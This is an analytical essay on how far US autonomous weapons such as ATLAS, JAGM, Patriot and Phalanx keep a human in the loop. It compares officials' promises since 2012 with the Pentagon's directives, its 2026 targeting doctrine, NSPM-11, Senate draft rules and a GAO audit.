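Don Reago, who directed the Army laboratory behind ATLAS, told Breaking Defense in March 2019 that in 30 years no senior Army leader had suggested to him taking the human out of the loop. Three months later Bruce Jette, the Army's head of acquisition, discussed reducing the human role. He had ordered an experimental "automated turret" that would use ATLAS, with a live-fire test planned for June 2020. A person would still control the trigger, but Jette said that in future a soldier might approve five targets at once, and the gun would then fire at them in sequence. One person might oversee "a platoon of unmanned guns", Breaking Defense reported.

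Jette called this having a man *on* the loop. By the usual definition, the man would still be *in* the loop, because the gun could not fire until someone approved the list. Under the directive, the system would probably be semi-autonomous, since an operator would have selected each target. These labels do little to show what would change, which is the delay between a soldier's look at a target and the shot. With ATLAS as the engineers described it, a soldier looks at each target immediately before the gun fires. With Jette's list, a soldier might approve the fifth target from a drone's picture, and the gun might fire after that vehicle's crew had climbed out with their hands up.

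Russell said that if a person approved an attack on a whole group, the algorithm would be making the recognition and firing decisions. This is a fair description when someone clears robots to fire on a group and leaves them to work out which vehicles belong to it. It overstates the algorithm's role in the case of Jette's five named targets, because the soldier would have seen each one.

#### The trial of 2020

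The live-fire test of ATLAS was delayed. By October 2020, 44 soldiers had tried the system at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland since August, but none had fired live ammunition with it. The Army wanted the soldiers' opinion of the controls. It had disabled the fire button for visiting reporters. The second A in ATLAS now stood for "Aided" instead of "Automated".

A reporter for Breaking Defense (2020) sat at a touchscreen showing infrared video of the range. The software had picked out dummy soldiers and vehicles and a real pick-up truck, and it showed close-ups of them in a column beside the video. When he tapped a close-up, an uncrewed turret 20 yards away swung its 50mm cannon towards the object. A connected fire-control system chose the ammunition, such as a burst of shells that would explode among infantry or a single armour-piercing round for a vehicle. The Army planned to add software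 that would rank the targets by how dangerous they were.

Ranking targets would give the software more influence than the controls suggest. If a gunner has two seconds to choose and the screen lists a truck first, the gunner will probably fire at the truck. The directive allows such ranking, and the gunner still chooses the target.

In a video, *Army Test-Drives Advanced Targeting System*, the Army claimed that ATLAS let crews attack three targets in the time they would normally need for one. The Army had asked for the same improvement in the 2019 notice, but it did not publish measurements with the claim. In October 2020, it planned to fire live rounds within about a month and then decide what to do next. There is little public information about ATLAS after that, and it is unclear whether the system was ever installed on a vehicle in service.

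### The missile that was said to choose its own vehicles

The Joint Air-to-Ground Missile was the only one of the seven systems close to being bought in large numbers as a weapon. The Center for Public Integrity wrote in 2019 that the missile could "pick out vehicles to attack without human say-so", and that the Pentagon had asked Congress for $367.3 million to buy 1,051 of them, or about $350,000 each. If the claim was correct as most readers would understand it, the Army was about to buy over a thousand offensive autonomous weapons.

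The article does not explain how the missile would choose. The budget request figures give the number of missiles and their price, but do not show who selects the target. A few paragraphs later, the Center also wrote that designers of new weapons still required humans to approve the use of lethal force. The two statements are compatible only if "human say-so" means approval of a particular vehicle and not the crew's decision to launch.

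The missile's seeker makes such a reading possible. The Army developed the missile to replace the Hellfire on its helicopters, and gave it two ways of finding a target. With laser guidance, a person chooses a vehicle by pointing a laser at it, and the missile flies to the reflected spot. With radar guidance, the missile can home in on a vehicle by itself. If the crew has picked out a tank and the radar follows that tank, the missile is an ordinary homing weapon. If the crew fires towards a column of tanks and the radar settles on one of them after launch, software has chosen the individual tank, although a person may have selected the column.

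The designers of Britain's Brimstone missile meant it to select and attack vehicles on its own after launch, using two algorithms. British commanders decided not to use it that way in Iraq because they were worried about civilian casualties and the law, and they spent a year having it redesigned so that pilots could pick the target. In Libya in 2011, two Tornados fired 22 Brimstones in autonomous mode at a convoy of eight military vehicles that had been shelling a town. The crews had chosen the convoy, and the missiles selected which vehicle each would hit. Observers saw seven of the vehicles in flames.

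In its later article, the Center cited Pentagon budget documents and wrote that the United States was developing a missile similar to Brimstone, but did not name it. The Center may have meant the Joint Air-to-Ground Missile, but a seeker similar to Brimstone's would not prove that American crews could use the missile in the same way.

The Center's claim about the American missile is therefore unconfirmed. It could be checked against the Army's technical description of the seeker and its instructions to helicopter crews. The Center was right if crews may launch into an area without having seen a vehicle there, but "without human say-so" was misleading if they must first find a vehicle or a particular group. The answer matters more now than in 2019 because the missile has since gone into service on Army and Marine Corps helicopters.

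## What officials said about human oversight, 2012 to 2020

In these years, Pentagon leaders usually told reporters who asked that a person would make the decision to kill. Three men gave most of these answers. Ashton Carter, who had signed the 2012 directive as deputy secretary of defense, became secretary in 2015. Robert Work was his deputy, and General Paul Selva of the Air Force was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest post in the US military. While promising limits on autonomy, all three also promoted artificial intelligence and called for more autonomy.

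Some of their colleagues had promised less human oversight. In *The Legal and Moral Problems of Autonomous Strike Aircraft*, Majumdar (2014) reported that Rear Admiral Mat Winter said a combat drone planned for aircraft carriers would have a "man-on-the-loop". A retired Navy official acknowledged that against an equal enemy, the only effective long-range strike drone might be one that could launch weapons without prior human consent.

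### Work's exception for speed

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work told an audience in Washington in 2015 that "humans should be the only ones to decide when to use lethal force". He immediately added that when an attack comes at machine speed, "we want to have a machine that can protect us" (*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, 2015).

His example was Iron Dome, the Israeli defence against rockets, which calculates where each rocket will land and does not fire at those heading for empty ground. By choosing which rockets to ignore, the system also chooses which ones to shoot at, so the example involves more than holding fire. Nobody is aboard a rocket, so little can go wrong unless the system mistakes an aircraft for one, as happened with Patriot in 2003.

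Work used the Pentagon's categories loosely. He listed "network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons" as the last of five building blocks of the new strategy, then a few minutes later called them "autonomous weapons". Under the directive, whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous can determine whether three senior officials have to approve it.

He also described how people and missiles might work together. In his example, seven missiles fly at a group of enemy ships, and one climbs to observe how the ships defend themselves. If it detects something not in its library, it reports back. Software suggests a response, and the mission commander changes the software of the next seven missiles before they launch. In this example, a person makes decisions between salvos but not while the missiles are in the air.

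Work described a narrower exception at a Washington Post event on 30 March 2016 (Pellerin gives the date). "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision," he said, according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*. The only exceptions would be for things faster than human reactions, "like cyber or electronic warfare". He did not list missile defence, his main example in December, though the word "like" leaves room for it. He admitted that the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" the issue.

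A month later in Brussels, Work said in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy* that artificial intelligence would empower people and would not make independent decisions on lethal force. He explained autonomy with the example of a self-parking car, in which a driver who presses the button delegates the parking decisions to the car.

The parking comparison works well for a missile that a crew sends after one particular destroyer, because the crew has chosen the target just as a driver chooses the parking space. It works less well for a missile sent to find any destroyer in a stretch of sea, which is more like a car told to find a space somewhere in town.

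### The "Terminator conundrum"

Selva introduced his best-known phrase, the "terminator conundrum", in a conversation on 21 January 2016, which is recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016). He said the military could already build vehicles that drove, sailed or flew themselves, and now had to ask whether it was willing to have ones that could attack an enemy. He named this problem after the films about killer robots. He asked how anyone would know what a machine was going to do if it could kill and had an intelligence of its own. He wanted a national and international debate about whether to take that step.

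Michael O'Hanlon, the moderator, objected that sea mines and some proposed loitering munitions were already early versions of such a machine. Selva answered that they were "robotic, but not intelligent". He said an engineer writes code that makes the mine detonate when it detects a certain acoustic signature, and because the signatures are known, so are the consequences. He would allow a learning machine to work out a signature for itself and identify a target, but a human would then have to decide whether to attack.

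Garamone's *Vice Chairman*, a story from the Pentagon's news service, reported the talk with the sub-heading "Always a Human in the Loop". It applied that phrase to remotely piloted vehicles, which a person flies. For mines, Selva said that humans write the code and tell the mine when it may detonate. These kinds of involvement are very different, because a drone pilot can look at a target before firing, while the engineer who wrote a mine's code will never know what set it off.

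Selva's distinction has some merit, because engineers can read and test fixed rules more easily than they can inspect what a machine has learned. But the Pentagon directive classifies weapons by whether a person or the machine selects the target, regardless of how the software works. Fixed rules can also have unexpected consequences. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that met criteria people had written.

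### "It is here" and "a decade or so away"

At CSIS in Washington on 25 August 2016, Selva made two statements that seem to conflict. Garamone (2016) quotes him as saying of robotic systems that can decide whether to cause harm, "It's not terribly refined, it's not terribly good, but it is here." The Washington Free Beacon's *No. 2 U.S. Military Officer* (2016) quotes him as saying "we're a decade or so away from that capability".

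The explanation is that his second statement referred only to an entirely robotic system that decides for itself, at the critical moment, whether to kill. He said he was not talking about a cruise missile, or about a mine that "requires a human to target it and release it" and then finds its target.

Both statements can be true. In 2016, anyone could wire a motion sensor to a machine gun. The gun would fire without a human decision, but it would shoot medics and animals as readily as soldiers. No machine could yet patrol a town, work out who was fighting and notice that a man was surrendering. A robot that could do so was perhaps ten years away, an estimate Selva attributed to "the technologists".

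Selva's wording was less clear than this explanation, because he described the machine that existed and the one that did not in almost the same terms. *The Terminator Dilemma*, a set of slides by Scharre, gives a longer version of the first quotation, in which the "notion" of a completely robotic system "is here". Selva was more likely talking about the technology than the idea, since people seldom call a notion "not terribly refined", but he may have meant only that the idea had arrived.

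Selva's refusal to build such a weapon was a policy decision that would hold whether the technology was ten years away or already available. He said there was a "fairly bright line" against the military developing tools that "absolve humans of the decision to inflict violence on the enemy". *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016), an article on Military.com, took this to mean that humans would always be involved.

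The line is less clear than it sounds. Elsewhere in the talk, Selva said the Pentagon would not absolve its leaders of the decision "to execute a military operation", or create weapons "wholly and utterly autonomous of human interaction". A commander who orders an operation and releases a drone to hunt for radars has made that decision and interacted with the weapon. By Selva's wording, the drone would be acceptable even if nobody knew which radar it would hit.

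Garamone's paraphrase is much stricter than anything Selva is quoted as saying. According to the paraphrase, Selva finds it unacceptable for an on-board computer to decide on deadly force within the limits of its program. That would rule out the automatic mode of Aegis.

Selva's estimate that the United States was about a decade away from a robot that could decide whom to kill did not cover cruise missiles. It therefore excluded the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which a human targets and releases before it finds its ship. This is why Rosenberg and Markoff could report the estimate in October 2016 and also report, without contradiction, that the United States had tested missiles that decide what to attack.

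He favoured international rules because without agreed limits nobody could tell who was breaking them, though he expected some countries and armed groups to break them anyway. Rosenberg and Markoff found no consensus inside the Pentagon on whether to seek a treaty or to build autonomous weapons in case an enemy built them.

### Carter's "never" and Work's "always"

In September 2016, on a flight home from a trip to court technology companies in Austin and San Francisco, Carter told reporters that "whenever it comes to the application of force, there will never be true autonomy", because there would be human beings "[in the loop]". Breaking Defense's *Killer Robots? ‘Never,’ Defense Secretary Carter Says* (2016) puts the last three words in brackets, which suggests that the reporter supplied them.

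Carter then described a looser kind of oversight, comparing an autonomous system to a subordinate commander who acts on what he learns on the spot but within bounds his superiors have set. When you send such a system to use force, Carter said, "you set things up" with orders and instructions that comply with the law of war and American military doctrine. On this account, a person can give such orders, lose contact with the system before it meets the enemy, and still have done everything Carter asked for.

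The reporter asked whether this amounted to unilateral disarmament. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, had publicly worried that insisting on human control would put the United States at a disadvantage against less scrupulous enemies. Two writers with Army backgrounds, Andrew Hill and Joseph Brecher, had compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side makes the choice both would prefer to avoid. If robots that wait for orders lose to robots that do not, both sides will stop requiring orders. Carter replied that autonomous decision-making would first be used for nonlethal tasks, such as scanning networks for weaknesses, but the objection concerned later uses.

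The following month, Work promised the New York Times that "there will always be a man in the loop" in decisions over life and death. He was responding to what he called the fear of "killer robots and Skynet" (Skynet is the hostile computer network in the Terminator films).

In the same article Peter Singer, who studies the future of war at the think tank New America, used submarines to explain why such promises might not last. The United States helped to negotiate a treaty against unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink civilian ships without first making sure the people on board are safe. On 7 December 1941, six hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Work's "always" was less formal than a treaty, since it was a remark in an interview. Work and Carter had both left office by the end of 2017.

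### What the United States told the United Nations

American diplomats were more cautious in Geneva, where government experts began formal United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2017. In papers it submitted over the next two years, the United States argued that people can control the use of force through how they design and test a weapon and the orders they give before launch, but it did not promise a person in the loop.

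An August 2018 paper on human-machine interaction described the goal as ensuring that weapons do what commanders and operators intend. It also pointed out a weakness in the demand for human control, since an operator who approves every strike by reflex controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado came close to this.

The American position is coherent, and it suits weapons such as Phalanx, which react too quickly for anyone to approve each shot. It is weakest when circumstances change after launch, such as when a sister ship takes the assigned destroyer's place. The missile would then not do what the crew intended, even though people had exercised every kind of control the papers describe.

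### The AI principles of February 2020

On 24 February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence, after advice from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts. The Pentagon's AI systems were to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

Two of these bear directly on targeting. Under "responsible", staff must exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care, and remain answerable for how they develop and use the technology. This closely follows the directive's wording. Under "governable", engineers must make it possible to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

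Neither principle requires a person to approve each target. "Governable" also leaves open whether a person or the system itself must deactivate the weapon. A person cannot deactivate a missile that has lost its data link, so its software would have to detect that something had gone wrong and break off the attack.

Work, who had left office by then, returned to the subject two months later in an online discussion with Paul Scharre. In CNAS's *Transcript from Military AI Applications* (2020), he says that appropriate human judgment must apply throughout an algorithm's design, testing and use. He says the Pentagon does not let a machine make a life-or-death decision on its own. He adds that the commander who uses a machine is accountable for its mistakes, because a machine cannot be a moral agent.

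He then says the human decides "what target or type of target or group of target to attack". After that, the machine "may do it all on its own".

The words "type of target" change the meaning of Work's earlier promise. A person who orders a missile to attack any destroyer of a certain class has chosen a type of target. Work would apparently say that a human had made the decision, but the weapon would probably count as autonomous under the directive.

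Work also told a new version of his story about seven missiles, in which the missiles communicate in flight and one turns on its radar and guides the rest as they approach from different directions. People have chosen the target, but no commander intervenes. Work said that tests of "this kind of stuff" were already under way.

### Loose speech or false reassurance

"Always a man in the loop" is a stricter standard than the directive sets, because the directive requires only appropriate levels of human judgment and allows a commander to exercise that judgment in advance.

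One explanation is that the officials were speaking loosely, and Work's remarks support this. He called the same weapons "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" in a single speech, and his exception for speed covered missile defence in one talk but seemed to omit it in another. If "the loop" includes everyone who designs, tests, orders and launches a weapon, someone is always in it. The Cipher Brief's *From Robots to Satellites* quotes him as saying that autonomy means only delegating authority to an unmanned system "in a very narrow sense". If he thought of autonomy that way, he could have made the promise sincerely.

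The other explanation is that Carter and Work offered the public a reassurance that the policy did not support. Carter's statement is harder to explain because he had signed the directive himself. In a GZERO Media clip titled *Ash Carter Explains How the U.S. Military Uses Autonomous Weapons*, he says that under it "there will not be weapons that are autonomous", but the directive contains a procedure for approving them. Majumdar, a journalist, correctly wrote in 2014 that it did not expressly forbid fully autonomous lethal weapons. Both Carter and Work had reasons to reassure people, since they needed engineers from an industry that was nervous about killer robots.

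Loose speech seems the better explanation for Work's statements, while Carter's statement about the directive was wrong, whatever his motive. Both men may have been sincere about their own intentions. Kendall would hardly have worried about a self-inflicted disadvantage if he had thought the talk of human control was for show. But these officials' intentions would not bind their successors. The Fiscal Times' *Will the US Unleash an Army of Killer Robots?* noted in 2016 that Carter would not be running the Pentagon forever. The directive also allowed Work himself, as deputy secretary, to waive most of the senior review in an urgent case.

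Either way, most people who heard "a man in the loop" would have pictured somebody looking at a target and deciding to fire.

### Five systems compared

Readers can check the official statements against five questions that apply to any system: who set the type of target, who set the search area, who picked the individual target, who chose the moment of launch, and who can recall the weapon. Sea Hunter carried no weapons, so in its case the answers are about following a submarine.

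| System | Type of target | Search area | Individual target | Moment of launch | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Range Anti-Ship Missile | People, who assign a ship before launch | People, through a starting cue and a route; largest permitted area unknown | People, in the one published test with several ships; whether software may choose within a class is unknown | The aircraft's crew | Crews can send updates while the data link works; whether they can call off an attack is unknown |
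| Sea Hunter | People | People | Software, by design | No weapon; software begins the trail | An operator, while the satellite link works; what happens without it is unknown |
| Patriot | People, through criteria in the software | People, by placing the battery | Operator in semi-automatic mode, computer in automatic mode | Operator in semi-automatic mode, computer in automatic mode | Operator can stop a launch in automatic mode; after launch, unknown |
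| Phalanx | People, through limits on speed and direction | The crew, by restricting where the gun may fire | Software, in automatic mode | Software, in automatic mode | The crew can stop the gun but not shells already fired |
| ATLAS | Engineers, through what the software recognises; full list unknown | Unknown | The gunner | The gunner | The gunner can hold fire; nobody can recall a shell |

Work's promise fits ATLAS fully, because only a gunner can fire the gun. It fits Patriot only in semi-automatic mode, and the battery that killed Lieutenant Nathan White in 2003 was in automatic mode.

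Phalanx in automatic mode has no man in the loop, despite the slogan. It is still consistent with the policy, because Work made an exception for attacks at machine speed and the directive exempts supervised defences. Selva's confidence in fixed rules fits Phalanx less well, because the *Jarrett*'s gun hit the *Missouri*.

Of the three accounts, Carter's describes the anti-ship missile most accurately, because people set things up in advance and the missile then acts on what it finds. A human is "in the loop" only if that phrase covers the crew's decision at launch. If crews can enter only a class of ship, the Pentagon's label of "semi-autonomous" would be wrong, though Work's 2020 formula would still describe the missile correctly.

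Officials' promises about lethal force did not apply to Sea Hunter because it was unarmed. DARPA described a human who was in control of the ship but not steering it. This matches what is known of the design, in which the operator is "on the loop", supervising the ship and able to intervene.

Carter, Work and Selva said little about recall, where the table has most of its unknowns. The Defense Science Board took the issue more seriously. Its 2016 study of autonomy, quoted by Breaking Defense, said that something will go wrong "sooner or later" and that people or other machines must then be able to "intervene, correct, or terminate actions". An anti-ship missile that has lost its data link can meet that condition only if its own software ends the attack.

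## Rules and doctrine on human control since 2020

In 2020 the Pentagon had a directive on autonomous weapons and a set of ethical principles for artificial intelligence, but had not explained how the two were related. It did so in a new version of the directive, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, approved on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flow chart to help officials determine whether a weapon needs the senior review.

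Horowitz, who led the update, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. That fairly describes the document as a whole, but some of the smaller changes affect ship-seeking missiles and crewless ships that carry guns.

### The 2023 directive compared with the 2012 text

The central rule, that people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", stayed the same. Scharre thought changing it would have been very significant, because American diplomats had built their position at the United Nations around the phrase. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, also stressed continuity and attributed the update to new technology, a reorganised Pentagon and a changed security environment. The Pentagon still does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

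| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The same |
| Limits on an attack | The time the commander and operator intended | The time, the area and other relevant conditions |
| Group of targets | Not defined | A particular formation or flotilla, but not a class or type |
| Supervised defence that needs no senior review | Weapons at staffed bases or on crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft | Also weapons elsewhere on a network, and weapons that defend crewless ships and vehicles |
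| Crewless platform that loses its data link | May attack only targets an operator has already selected | No separate rule |
| Changes to an approved autonomous weapon | No specific rule on a repeat review | New review if the software, mission or targets differ substantially |
| Who may ask for a waiver | Three named officials | Any one of four named officials |

#### What the Pentagon added

The new limit on area is the most relevant addition for missiles that search for their targets. Scharre takes it to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. However, the commander decides how large the area is, and the directive sets no maximum.

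Under the new definition of a target group, an operator who sends a missile after one known enemy squadron has selected a target, even if the missile then chooses which ship to hit. Naming only a class of destroyer does not count as selecting a target. The Navy could therefore still give a missile a good deal of choice without referring it to the senior officials.

The Department of Defense now limits the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons to those with no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". If the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile had a mode for hunting a class of ship across a wide area, the Pentagon could no longer exempt it on the grounds that crews normally assign it one ship. But the test still depends on intention, so a capability that nobody plans to use would not count.

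Before formal development, officials must now verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", such as a ferry sailing near the assigned destroyer. The 2012 criteria did not list this separately. Before the weapon is fielded, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and the service must have a way to monitor it afterwards. The technology and data behind the weapon must also be explainable to the people responsible for it. Scharre connects that requirement to deep learning, in which software learns from examples and often produces results that its own engineers cannot easily explain.

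The rewrite also closed some of the administrative gaps that may have kept weapons from reaching a review. Officials must record why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before it enters service. A new working group advises the services on whether a weapon needs the review. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows weapons policy, thought the clearer process was meant to make it easier to bring autonomous weapons into use. The process could also catch more weapons that need a review, since programme managers who know whom to ask are more likely to ask.

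#### What it loosened or dropped

In 2012 the Pentagon required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. In 2023 it changed the wording to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The newer wording is more realistic, because no tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy trying to fool it, but it also gives officials more discretion to approve weapons.

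The exemption for supervised defence also widened. On a crewed ship, it covers only local defence against attacks that come quickly or in large numbers. Scharre noticed that the Pentagon did not repeat this condition for weapons that defend crewless ships. If the Navy put an automatic gun on a successor to Sea Hunter, the gun could apparently fire at a slowly approaching boat without the senior officials ever having reviewed the weapon. An operator would have to supervise it, but nobody would be on board to switch it off by hand.

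The later text omits the 2012 rule on lost communications. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect, but engineers now have to work out from it how an armed drone must behave without a communications link, which the 2012 text stated directly.

The Department of Defense's 2012 text also expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver for urgent cases. The 2023 text has no such exception, so a waiver could free the senior officials from confirming that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The services must still arrange a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify, under a different part of the directive that the waiver does not mention.

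Human Rights Watch called the new directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons. The group also asked who decides when a weapon needs the senior review.

### The "AI-first" memo and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced in a memo that it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force" (quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR article). The same month Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, complained in a speech at the rocket company SpaceX about decisions that take committees months or years. He said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

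Hegseth was talking about military AI in general, including office software as well as weapons. Applied to weapons, though, his view conflicts with the directive, whose stated purpose is to reduce failures that lead to unintended attacks. Imperfect alignment in a targeting system is one cause of such failures.

Early in the year the Pentagon also fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and supplies tools for the Pentagon's classified networks. According to the Bloomberg article carried by NDTV, Anthropic insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

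The objection about reliability could stop applying as the technology improves, and the directive already requires the Pentagon to test for reliability. The company's demand for a final human decision goes beyond the directive, which lets people exercise their judgment before a weapon has found a target. But it closely resembles what Ashton Carter and Robert Work, then the Pentagon's leaders, promised reporters in 2016.

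### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine sets out how the armed forces decide what to fire at. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision without announcing it, and Bloomberg reporters who saw the document described it in June. The previous update was from September 2024, and the latest public edition is from 2018.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as having a human in the loop. It predicts that these will be followed by "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", usually called humans on the loop. It also says that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

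The Navy has had weapons that start an action while people watch since it installed the Phalanx gun in the 1980s. The Pentagon now also foresees this arrangement in the process by which its forces choose targets, which covers attacks as well as self-defence. How large a change this is depends on what "actions" means. Software initiates an action when it turns a satellite camera towards a suspicious truck, and also when it launches a missile at the truck. The passages that Bloomberg quoted do not make clear which of these the Pentagon means.

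The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and acknowledges that depending on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation cannot replace human thinking.

The 2023 directive requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to write doctrine consistent with it. The doctrine does not authorise any weapon, and under the directive an offensive weapon that chose its own targets would still have to go through the senior review.

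#### The Pentagon's reply

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Earlier that day, the Pentagon had announced new AI tools for battle management and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described them as a network of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) and promised that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision.

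The official's reply and the chapter do not contradict each other, because the official described what the Pentagon's AI does now and the chapter describes what it may do later. But someone who read only the official's reply would not learn that the Pentagon was planning for the practice to change.

Even for the present, the reply is accurate only if "AI" is defined narrowly. Phalanx in automatic mode and Aegis in Auto-Special mode both select and fire at targets by themselves. The official presumably did not count their software, which follows fixed rules, as AI. The directive does not make this distinction. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile is consistent with the reply if one accepts the Pentagon's view that the crew has already selected the ship.

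Work also used the word "always" in 2016. Over ten years the public assurance hardly changed, while the doctrine moved on to systems that act under human monitoring and perhaps to systems that act without it.

### The memorandum of June 2026 and the missing update

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that.

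The memorandum does not specify what should change in the directive. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It does not mention human judgment, and the phrase "human oversight" appears only in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for such oversight.

AI systems must, however, be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it as needed. This is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop, since people can correct a system that has started an action without them. Taken literally, the requirement would be hard to meet for an anti-ship missile that has lost its data link, because nobody can monitor or correct the missile before it hits something. The words "as needed" probably leave enough room to approve such a missile.

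Another clause seems to refer to the dispute with Anthropic, though it names no company. It requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The clause is slightly narrower, because it requires a pattern of conduct. But a supplier that wanted to keep its model out of autonomous weapons would still have good reason to worry about losing its contracts.

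Just Security described the update to the directive as pending on 24 July. By early December, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of a revised text. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a version without publishing it, although it released both earlier versions. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days, so some of the new rules may be secret. The 2023 directive remains the latest public text, so outsiders can't tell whether any newer version keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

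### The Senate committee's rules

Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill, which included rules on autonomous weapons. The committee's Republican majority accepted most of these rules from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's move towards autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

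The draft would turn the directive's standard of human judgment and its senior review into law, so a future secretary of defense could not drop them by signing a new directive. It would also give the standard some content. A system would have to:

- let human operators supervise it;
- give them a way to intervene or end an attack;
- have a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- send them enough data to monitor it;
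- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

These requirements would suit a drone with a working link or a gun with a crew beside it, but they are much harder to apply to a missile that flies for an hour through jamming and is destroyed on impact. The crew that fired it could not intervene, and the missile's record of why it chose that ship would be lost unless it had been transmitted first. Congress would have to exempt such missiles, accept an automatic cut-off as a form of intervention, or require a link that an enemy cannot easily jam. The Pentagon could also argue that a missile it classes as semi-autonomous does not fall under the strictest rules.

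The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and would create a central record of failures and near misses. The committee assigned the Pentagon's test office to check that autonomous systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The office's reports are the main public source on how poorly the Navy's tests of the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile matched combat, so the cut could weaken the new rules even if Congress passed them all.

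### The audit of ten AI projects

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of AI projects at the Pentagon. Its staff surveyed one official from each of ten projects, out of more than 300 in progress. Some of the ten weapons and tools identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance data or help with tactical decisions.

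The auditors compared the projects with six tenets for responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo, which call for testing and monitoring among other things. Most of the officials' teams had taken at least initial steps to follow them. The other answers that KJZZ reported were less reassuring:

| Answer | Officials, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the project in operations | 6 |
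| The project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project once it was in use | 3 |

A careful team ought to find risks, so the first figure is not bad news in itself, and the four teams that reported none may have looked less carefully. Ten projects are also too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage.

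The third figure is more worrying. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are only guidance, but the directive is binding and requires the services to provide for monitoring of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons when their software or surroundings change. If any of those three projects is a weapon, the official asked about it did not know whether the Pentagon would follow its own rule. The published counts do not show how many of the ten are weapons.

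The division that teaches staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. They recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and define more clearly the role of the office overseeing responsible AI. The Pentagon agreed, but had not acted on either recommendation by 22 October.

### A command for autonomous warfare

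While the office for responsible AI was short of staff, the Pentagon asked for roughly $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for fiscal 2027. That is about 240 times the $225 million the group began with when it was created late in 2025. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had also ordered the creation of a single manager for crewless systems who answers directly to the Pentagon's leaders.

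On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, who would supply drones and robots to all the services. The US military has 11 combatant commands, and the last new one was Space Command in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, leads Project Agincourt, the team that is to set up the new command by 1 October 2027.

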